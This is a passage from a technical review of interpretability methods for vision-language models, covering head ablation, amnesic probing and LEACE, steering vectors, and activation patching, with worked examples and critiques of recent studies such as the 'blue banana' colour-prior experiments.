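When the man has the hat, removing either head leaves the result at 1, so an experimenter who tests one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both changes the result to 0.

Mann and colleagues saw a similar pattern with individual numbers in LLaVA's hidden states. Changing any one of the five numbers that their probe selected hardly affected accuracy. Removing all five lowered it by two points, but that is only four questions out of 200, so the evidence is weak. Jiang and colleagues suppressed random heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Suppressing up to 10% of the heads had little effect, but suppressing more than 25% made performance fall sharply.

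The opposite error is also possible, since zeroing a head can cause damage unrelated to the information it carries. Suppose a head outputs 5 + r, where r is +1 or −1 depending on who has the hat, and a later layer subtracts 5 to recover r. Setting the head's output to zero makes the later layer compute −5, a value that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average, 5, makes the later layer compute 0, which removes only the information about the hat. Disabling random heads partly controls for this problem, but the selected heads may have larger outputs. A better control would disable heads from the same layers with outputs of similar size.

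Even if disabling a head causes a specific loss, that does not show that the head matters because of the pattern in its heat map, since disabling it removes everything it passes on, from every position. VisualBERT's best heads for syntactic grounding may attend mostly to words, so disabling one could also interrupt a link between words in the caption. One of these heads is the best for both direct objects and objects of prepositions, so disabling it would not show which of these links the model needed.

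### An experiment on syntactic grounding

None of the heads disabled in these ablations were chosen because they link a verb to the image region of its subject, so the results don't show whether that link is a step in the computation or only a side effect. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* leaves relations between objects to future work.

The mirrored photographs and captions of Nikolaus and colleagues would make a suitable test. The retrained VisualBERT would not be a suitable model, because it scored below chance on them and so has no measurable ability to lose. The published UNITER did much better (0.54) and has the same basic design. The experiment could go as follows:

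1. Score UNITER's heads on one set of annotated captions, and keep those that link verbs to their subjects more often than a rule that picks the nearest noun's region. Confirm the choice on new captions, including some like "The man beside the woman is wearing a hat", where that rule fails.
2. Show the model the man in the hat beside the woman in glasses. In the chosen heads, exchange the attention weights from "wearing" to the two people, and leave all other weights in that step unchanged.
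3. Measure the margin between the score for "A man is wearing a hat" and the score for "A man is wearing glasses", before and after the exchange.
4. Repeat the exchange in other heads from the same layers that attend to the two people about as strongly.

Exchanging the weights makes "wearing" draw more on the woman, so if UNITER uses the link, the margin in favour of the hat should shrink or reverse. Removing the link would be a weaker test, because it might lower both captions' scores equally. If a head attends to the two people almost equally, exchanging the weights will change little, and the experimenter could instead move all the weight on both people to the woman.

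The experimenter should change one head first, then all the chosen heads together, in case some compensate for others. With 1,292 mirrored pairs, the standard error of a score near 0.54 is about 1.4 percentage points, so the test could detect a fairly small drop. The margin would show smaller effects that do not change which caption the model ranks higher.

A second version would replace each chosen head's whole output with its average, on both full and cropped pictures. If these heads link people with what they wear, the loss should be larger on full pictures than on cropped ones.

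If exchanging the weights in the chosen heads reduces the margin, but doing the same in the control heads does not, UNITER uses syntactic grounding to judge these captions. If neither exchanging the weights nor replacing the outputs has any effect, even on all the chosen heads at once, the link between the verb and its subject is probably a side effect for this task. If replacing the outputs reduces the margin but exchanging the weights does not, the model needs these heads for something other than that link.

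## Erasing, adding and swapping information inside the model

Disabling a head removes everything it passes on. Editing a hidden state can be more selective, because it can change one direction (a weighted combination of the state's numbers) and leave the rest alone. Researchers use such edits to erase information, add information, or swap in what the model computed from another input.

### Projecting out a direction

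Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used to erase grammatical properties from BERT, starts from an ordinary linear probe. The probe finds a direction w along which the hidden states differ. If w has length 1, the experimenter replaces each state h with

h′ = h − (w · h) w

The dot product w · h measures how far h extends along w, so h′ no longer extends in that direction at all. The full procedure is:

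1. Train a linear probe for the property on the hidden states.
2. Project out the directions that the probe uses, one for each label.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and project out its directions too. Continue until a new probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining states to the rest of the model and measure the main task, which for BERT is predicting words.
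5. Go back to the original states, remove the same number of random directions, and measure the main task again.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. It is (2, 1) when the man has the hat and (−0.4, −2.2) when he has the glasses, and the probe finds w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · h is 2 for the hat and −2 for the glasses, and the projection gives

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

(−0.4, −2.2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

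The two states are now identical, so no probe can tell them apart. The effect on the answer depends on what the later layers use. If the model outputs "hat" whenever the second number is positive, it was right both times before the erasure and outputs "glasses" both times afterwards. But if the later layers use only 0.8a − 0.6b from a state (a, b), that value is 1 for both states, before and after the erasure, so the answer doesn't change.

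The projection also changed the first number, from 2 and −0.4 to 0.8 in both cases. Anything else the model stored there is damaged too, and the damage grows with the number of directions removed. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, and erasing dependency labels took 738 directions. Accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.12% to 7.05%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.31%, so most of the damage had little to do with grammar. The result for coarse parts of speech is more convincing, because erasing them took 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.92%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.65%.

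Elazar and colleagues also restored the erased property by attaching a small vector for the correct label to each state, then retrained the final prediction step. If the model had lost only that property, this should restore its accuracy. It did for coarse parts of speech, where accuracy rose to 97.26%. For dependency labels accuracy reached only 73.78%, so the projection had also removed other information that the model needed.

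Their best-known finding is that probe accuracy did not track a property's importance to the model. Across six properties, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of erasure was between -0.1 and 0.1. For example, a probe labelled names of people and places with 93.53% accuracy and dependency relations with 76.00%, but erasing names lowered the model's score by 11 points, while erasing dependency relations lowered it by 87.

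However, this comparison uses raw accuracy, and always guessing the most common label gives 86.09% for names but only 11.44% for dependency relations. If we instead rank the six properties by the probe's gain over such guessing, the correlation with the damage from erasing them is 0.77. With only six properties, neither correlation is statistically reliable. It is better evidence that BERT encoded where phrases begin, yet erasing this information did no harm. But that result depends on the task. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, the same erasure lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, slightly more than random removal did (to 57.46%).

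### Removing less besides the target

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection trains no probe. For each label, it takes the difference between the average state with that label and the average of all other states, and projects out that direction. LEACE also works in a single step, and provably removes all linear information about the property. The table compares the paper's results on BERT with the original ones. Accuracy without erasure is 94.12%.

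| Property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | Repeated probes | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine parts of speech | Repeated probes | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
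| Coarse parts of speech | Repeated probes | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

On this evidence, BERT still uses all three properties, but erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than 87. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy rose above 96% for every property with either method. In their rerun of the repeated probes, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal did for two of the three properties, so that run alone would not show that BERT uses those two.

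Random removal is a weak control for the gentler methods, however. A random direction in a large space contains very little of a typical state, so removing 12 of them hardly changes anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested whether models trained on images use visual structure when they answer questions in text alone. In each model, they projected out the direction from the average image state to the average text state. As controls, they chose directions that remove as much of the state as this one does.

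In one VLM, Chameleon-7B, doing this at a single layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on questions about following directions through a space and raised it by 5.6 points on questions of pure logic. When the test covered the first eight layers, accuracy fell 15.2 points more on the spatial questions than on the logical ones. With control directions of matched size, it fell 1.9 points less on the spatial questions, so the amount removed does not explain the effect.

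Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that probes and erasure gave different results in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that interpret and generate images. Probes could read spatial information from the pathway that interprets images, but none of the directions they erased there, singly or in sets, specifically harmed performance on spatial questions. Erasing a single direction from the pathway that generates images did specifically harm performance on those questions.

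Erasure can also have no effect when the model almost certainly needs the information. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tests erasure on a task with a known solution. The model judges whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one noun phrase replaced. "A man is wearing a red hat" implies that a man is wearing a hat, but "No man is wearing a red hat" does not imply that no man is wearing a hat. The right answer depends on how the two phrases are related and on whether the context reverses the inference, as "no" does.

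One of their models had 79.79% accuracy, and probes found both features in its final state. Erasing either feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and erasing both changed it by 0.3. Even erasing all the information about the right answer that linear probes could detect lowered accuracy by only 1.57 points. Rozanova and colleagues think the method removed too few directions from a large state to affect accuracy much. The model may also have used a nonlinear form of the features, which a linear projection leaves in place. The researchers suggest doing the reverse, keeping only the directions the probes found and checking how much of the task the model can still do.

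If a state stores who has the hat only in a nonlinear form, amnesic probing has nothing to erase, so it cannot test whether the model uses that information.

### Adding a direction

An experimenter can also push a state further along a direction, which researchers call steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is usually the average state for inputs with some property minus the average state for inputs without it, and α sets the strength. Researchers have to choose a layer at which to add v, and the layer where a probe predicts the property most accurately seems a natural choice.

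Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested that choice in three models that take text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions such as joy and anger at every layer. Then they added an emotion's direction at one layer at a time while the model wrote text, and a separate classifier judged the emotion of the result. The added vector had 12% of the length of the state. Counting layers from 0, the best ones were:

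| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the joy direction at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, and adding a random direction there did the same. Adding the joy direction at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, and adding it at four layers at once raised it by 0.55. Wang, Dang and colleagues describe a 26-fold gap, but that compares four layers with layer 27 alone. The ratio between layers 18 and 27 is about seven. Neither ratio means much, because the effect at layer 27 could be zero.

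The evidence comes mainly from two of the three models. In the third, MiniCPM, steering four layers at once raised joy by only 0.022, with an interval that included zero, so the peak at layer 19 may be noise. Probes were still of some use as a guide, since in all three models steering tended to work somewhat better at layers where the probe performed well, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.55.

The last layer is a poor place to steer because no attention step follows it, so a change to the state at one word cannot reach the states at other words. The change can only alter the choice of the next word, through the output matrix. Wang, Dang and colleagues give a related explanation based on the logit lens. A word for the target emotion typically first entered the model's 50 most likely next words at layer 23, which suggests that the output was largely determined by layer 27. Probing, by contrast,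 requires only a state from which the emotion is easy to read, whether or not any computation follows.

### Swapping states between two runs

Added vectors can produce states that no real input would. Activation patching reduces this problem by taking the replacement from another run of the same model. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The model runs on both prompts, then runs on the second again with one state copied from the first run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied state carried information that changed the answer.

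If the answer stays the same, the state may still contain the information. Later layers may not read it, or they may overwrite it with what they read from other positions. An unchanged answer therefore does not support the further claim in *PatchLens* that the information was elsewhere.

A small experiment in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that the information a probe can read from a model and the information the model uses can differ in either direction. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. It answers from a summary token that collects information from the patches. They copied states between a picture with two shapes and the same picture with one shape removed, and separately trained linear probes to read the count.

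| State | Probe reads the count | Copying the state changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape, final layers | Yes | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

In the final layers, the summary token apparently no longer draws on the patches, so their contents don't affect the answer. In the middle layers, it already has a good estimate of the count but still draws on the patches, which come from the original picture and can restore the original count. The most surprising result is in the first row, where Huang and Chang copied a shape that was in both pictures. The visible number of shapes stayed the same, yet the answer changed from one to two. In pictures with three or four shapes, the copied states moved the answer toward the full count, but often not all the way, so they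 seem to carry a partial signal that later layers turn into a number.

A positive result can mislead as well, especially if the experimenter swaps only one direction of a state. Suppose a state is (1, 0) for one picture and (−1, 0) for another. Later layers ignore the first number and read only the second, which is always 0. Swapping the whole state changes nothing. But now swap only the part along v = (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.6 in one state and −0.6 in the other:

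(1, 0) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.28, −0.96)

The second number has moved from 0 to −0.96, so the answer may change even though the model never uses the difference between the two pictures. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found this pattern in a text model. Swapping along directions a search program had selected very often changed the facts in the model's output, while swapping the whole output of the same layer did not. A direction that changes the answer is therefore convincing only if swapping the whole state also changes it.

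### Blue bananas

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used patching to study language priors in ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They showed the models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and asked what colour each object was. Depending on the model, the colour in the picture beat the usual colour in 58% to 96% of 493 cases.

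The models encoded the colour about equally well whether they answered correctly or not. The hidden states for the blue and the ordinary banana were about as far apart for right answers as for wrong ones, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. Linear probes detected the attribute a tenth of the way through each network, and in the seven smaller models the probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between right and wrong answers. Distance doesn't isolate colour, because any difference between two pictures increases it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

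They also report that the final gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" predicts a model's success much better than the strength of encoding (correlations of 0.85 and 0.20 across seven models). But they count a case as a success if "blue" has the higher final score, so the gap and the success rate are necessarily correlated.

The patching test ran nine of the ten models on the blue banana and, at one layer near the middle of the network, copied in states from a run on a yellow banana. Copying only the last token's state, as researchers often do with text models, changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 0% to 1% of cases. Copying the states of all tokens changed it in 60% to 84%.

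The second result follows from how a transformer works. In these models, the layers after any given layer receive only the token states from that layer, so the next word depends only on those states. If all of them come from the yellow banana picture, the model must give the answer it gives for that picture. The figures of 60% to 84% therefore only count how often a model says "blue" for one picture and "yellow" for the other. Replacing all the states at any layer would give the same result, so it does not show that the chosen layer is special. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches a single position for this reason and calls patching every position uninformative.

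Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also note that no answer changed from "yellow" to "blue". The copied states always came from the ordinary picture, so there was no reason to expect that change.

Copying only some of the states is informative because the rest still come from the blue banana. The table shows how many answers out of 100 changed from the colour in the picture to the usual colour.

| Model | All tokens | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
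|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

At this depth, the colour that decides the answer is still mostly in the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the text tokens must also have carried some information about the colour, because replacing them along with the image tokens changed 25 more answers than replacing the image tokens alone. Replacing only the text tokens had no effect because the image tokens could still supply the colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the text tokens contribute nothing, which this result contradicts.

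They then tried to steer the models to rely more on the picture. At every token, they added the difference between the average state for altered pictures and the average for ordinary ones. The best setting for InternVL2-8B used features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits states into many separate features) and raised accuracy from 83.6% to 87.4%, correcting 14 of 293 answers and spoiling 3. Steering worked best in early layers and did almost nothing near the depth where "blue" overtakes "yellow". It seems that the models have already done much of the computation that decides between the colours by then.

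### What the last token has received

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say that patching the last token fails in VLMs. Results from other layers suggest that they patched it at too early a layer. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, patched the last token at every layer of Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model pictures of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one.

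Suppose the original picture has red, green and blue squares and the question asks for the left one. In the other run the squares are brown, grey and black and the question asks for the right one. Copying the last token's state from the second run into the first has three different effects, depending on the layer:

- In layers 0 to 19, the answer stays red.
- In layers 20 to 22, it becomes blue, the right-hand square of the original picture.
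- In layers 23 to 27, it becomes black, the answer from the other run.

The last token thus receives the position of the square first and its colour afterwards. Blue is the right answer in neither run, so the model could reach it only by combining a position from one run with a colour from the other, which is good evidence about how it computes the answer. In worked examples for the same model, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched layer 18, just before patching the last token becomes effective. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar shift in text models, where patching is effective at the subject of a sentence in earlier layers and at the final token in later ones.

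*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses 197 pairs of pictures to study the last token. In each pair, one picture is edited to change a familiar number, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138, it gave the same answer after the edit.

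Zhou and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe at each of the model's 36 layers to read the count from the last token. The training examples were ordinary photographs that the model had counted correctly, so they included no edited pictures such as three-legged birds. When the model gave the familiar number for an edited picture, a probe at some intermediate layer still gave the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases. The figure was 62.5% for a larger version of the model. Success at any one of many layers counts, so chance could inflate these figures. Measuring how often the probes detect three legs in pictures of ordinary ostriches would show by how much.

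The comparison within pairs is more reliable. For each pair, let u be the change in the probe's preference for the edited number over the familiar one when the edited picture replaces the ordinary one. Let M be the same change in the model's own output. Zhou and colleagues fitted

M = a + βu

with u in standard deviations and a separate a for each type of picture. A large β means that pairs in which the probe reacts strongly to the edit are also those in which the output does. For the average over layers 12 to 23, β was 0.12, and over layers 24 to 35 it was 0.88. Two other models showed the same late rise.

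They also patched the last token, copying its state from the run on the edited picture into the run on the ordinary one. They measured how far this moved the output towards the edited number, as a difference in log-odds. The shift was small through the middle layers, then rose from 0.067 after layer 26 to 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 after the last layer. Patching within layer 27 showed that the jump came from its attention step. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the visual evidence has little effect on the output until the final layers.

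But patching the last token must have more effect late in the model. Before the first layer, the last token is the same piece of text in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. After the last layer, the answer depends on this token alone, so swapping it gives exactly the output for the edited picture. In any model that reacts to the edit, the effect must therefore rise from 0 to its full value, here 0.301. After a patch in an early layer, the token can also draw on the ordinary picture's image tokens again in the many layers that follow. The late rise in β has a similar cause, since a probe on the last layer reads the same state from which the model computes its answer.

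The experiment shows when the information reaches the last token. Patching had 22% of its full effect just before layer 27 and 74% just after, so a large part arrives in one attention step. The results don't imply that earlier states are unimportant, because before layer 27 most of the relevant information is at other tokens, and swapping all the states at an early layer would also produce the full effect.

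Even the full effect is small. A change of 0.301 in log-odds multiplies the odds of the edited number against the familiar one by only 1.35, which is rarely enough to change an answer. The picture of the third leg therefore influences the output only weakly, and the patching results for the last token cannot show where most of its influence was lost.

To see whether benchmarks penalise such weak influence, Zhou and colleagues blurred the images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until no outlines remained. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step, which rules out answers that changed and then changed back by chance. On average, 32% of answers were unchanged for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 29% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48% for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

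On RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE test for whether an object is in a photograph, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, while the answers that stayed the same were 93.3% accurate. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the model getting credit for answers that do not respond to visual detail. But a model that looks carefully and says "no" whenever it cannot see the object would produce similar numbers, because the blur would leave all its correct "no" answers unchanged and turn most of its "yes" answers into "no". As with other tests that remove part of the image, an unchanged answer has several possible explanations.

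### Looking in the wrong place

Cui and colleagues also looked for the tokens that hold the order of the squares. The obvious candidates are the image tokens that cover the squares. For example, in a picture with a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, they replaced the red square's tokens with those of a red square on the right of another picture, and the blue square's tokens with those of a blue square on the left. The colours stayed where they were, so only the information about position changed. If the model gets position from the squares' tokens, its answer should now place the blue square on the left.

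This did not reliably change the answer at any layer. But probes had also found the order in the background, in vertical strips above and below each square. When Cui and colleagues swapped the whole strips, the answer switched to the other square at every layer up to about layer 24 of 28. The first test alone could have led an experimenter to conclude wrongly that the model does not use any information about order in its image tokens.

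The strips differ from the squares in size as well as content. Qwen2-VL-7B divided these pictures into 12 × 12 tokens. Each square covers four tokens, and each strip is four tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the picture, swapping two of them replaces 96 of the 144 image tokens, while swapping the two squares replaces only eight. Swapping only the background, or other groups of 96 tokens, would help to separate the effect of the background from the effect of the number of tokens replaced.

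The squares' tokens also carry information about order. Cui and colleagues removed the order that comes from the vision encoder by replacing each square's tokens with those of a lone square in the centre of a picture, and the background's tokens with those of an empty picture. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, where guessing gives 33%. With these replacements in place, swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 changed the answer. The language model had evidently computed the order itself and stored it in the squares' tokens. In the intact model this serves as a backup, but swapping the squares' tokens alone does not reveal it, because the strips still supply the order from the vision encoder.

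Results differed in other models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping strips had no effect in the initial image tokens but worked from layer 1 onwards, because the vision encoder also feeds features directly into the first layers of the language model. In Pixtral-12B, swapping strips worked only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which the squares' tokens mattered after the vision encoder's order was gone. Pixtral's language model therefore seems to build the order mostly by itself. Pixtral was also much less accurate on the original task, at 55%.

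To test the result on natural photographs, Cui and colleagues added the directions found by their position probes to all the image tokens, a method that requires no knowledge of where the objects are. This corrected 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40% of Gemma 3 4B's on questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. Adding random directions corrected 13% and 10%, respectively.

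These are upper limits, because the experimenters could choose the best strength for each photograph after seeing the result. When they fixed the strength on one set of errors and tested it on another, Qwen's rates were 32% for horizontal questions and 38% for vertical ones, against 16% and 19% for random directions. This test used only 52 errors in total. Still, the probe's directions affected the answers, whereas adding a joy direction at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, where probes read emotion best, had no clear effect. Cui and colleagues added their directions before the language model's first layer, so every later layer could use them.

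A null result from patching may therefore mean that the experimenter changed the wrong tokens, the wrong layer, or only one of several copies. For example, patching the tokens over the man's head may miss the relation between the man and the hat. The vision encoder may have spread that relation across background tokens, and the language model may have moved it to the text tokens by the time the experimenter intervenes.

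The experimenter can search more safely by first replacing all the states at a layer with those from the mirrored photograph, which must produce the answer for that photograph. The experimenter can then leave one group of tokens at a time out of the full swap, and also swap each group on its own. If swapping the man's tokens alone has no effect, but leaving them out of the full swap weakens its effect, the man's tokens carry the relation and other tokens carry a copy.
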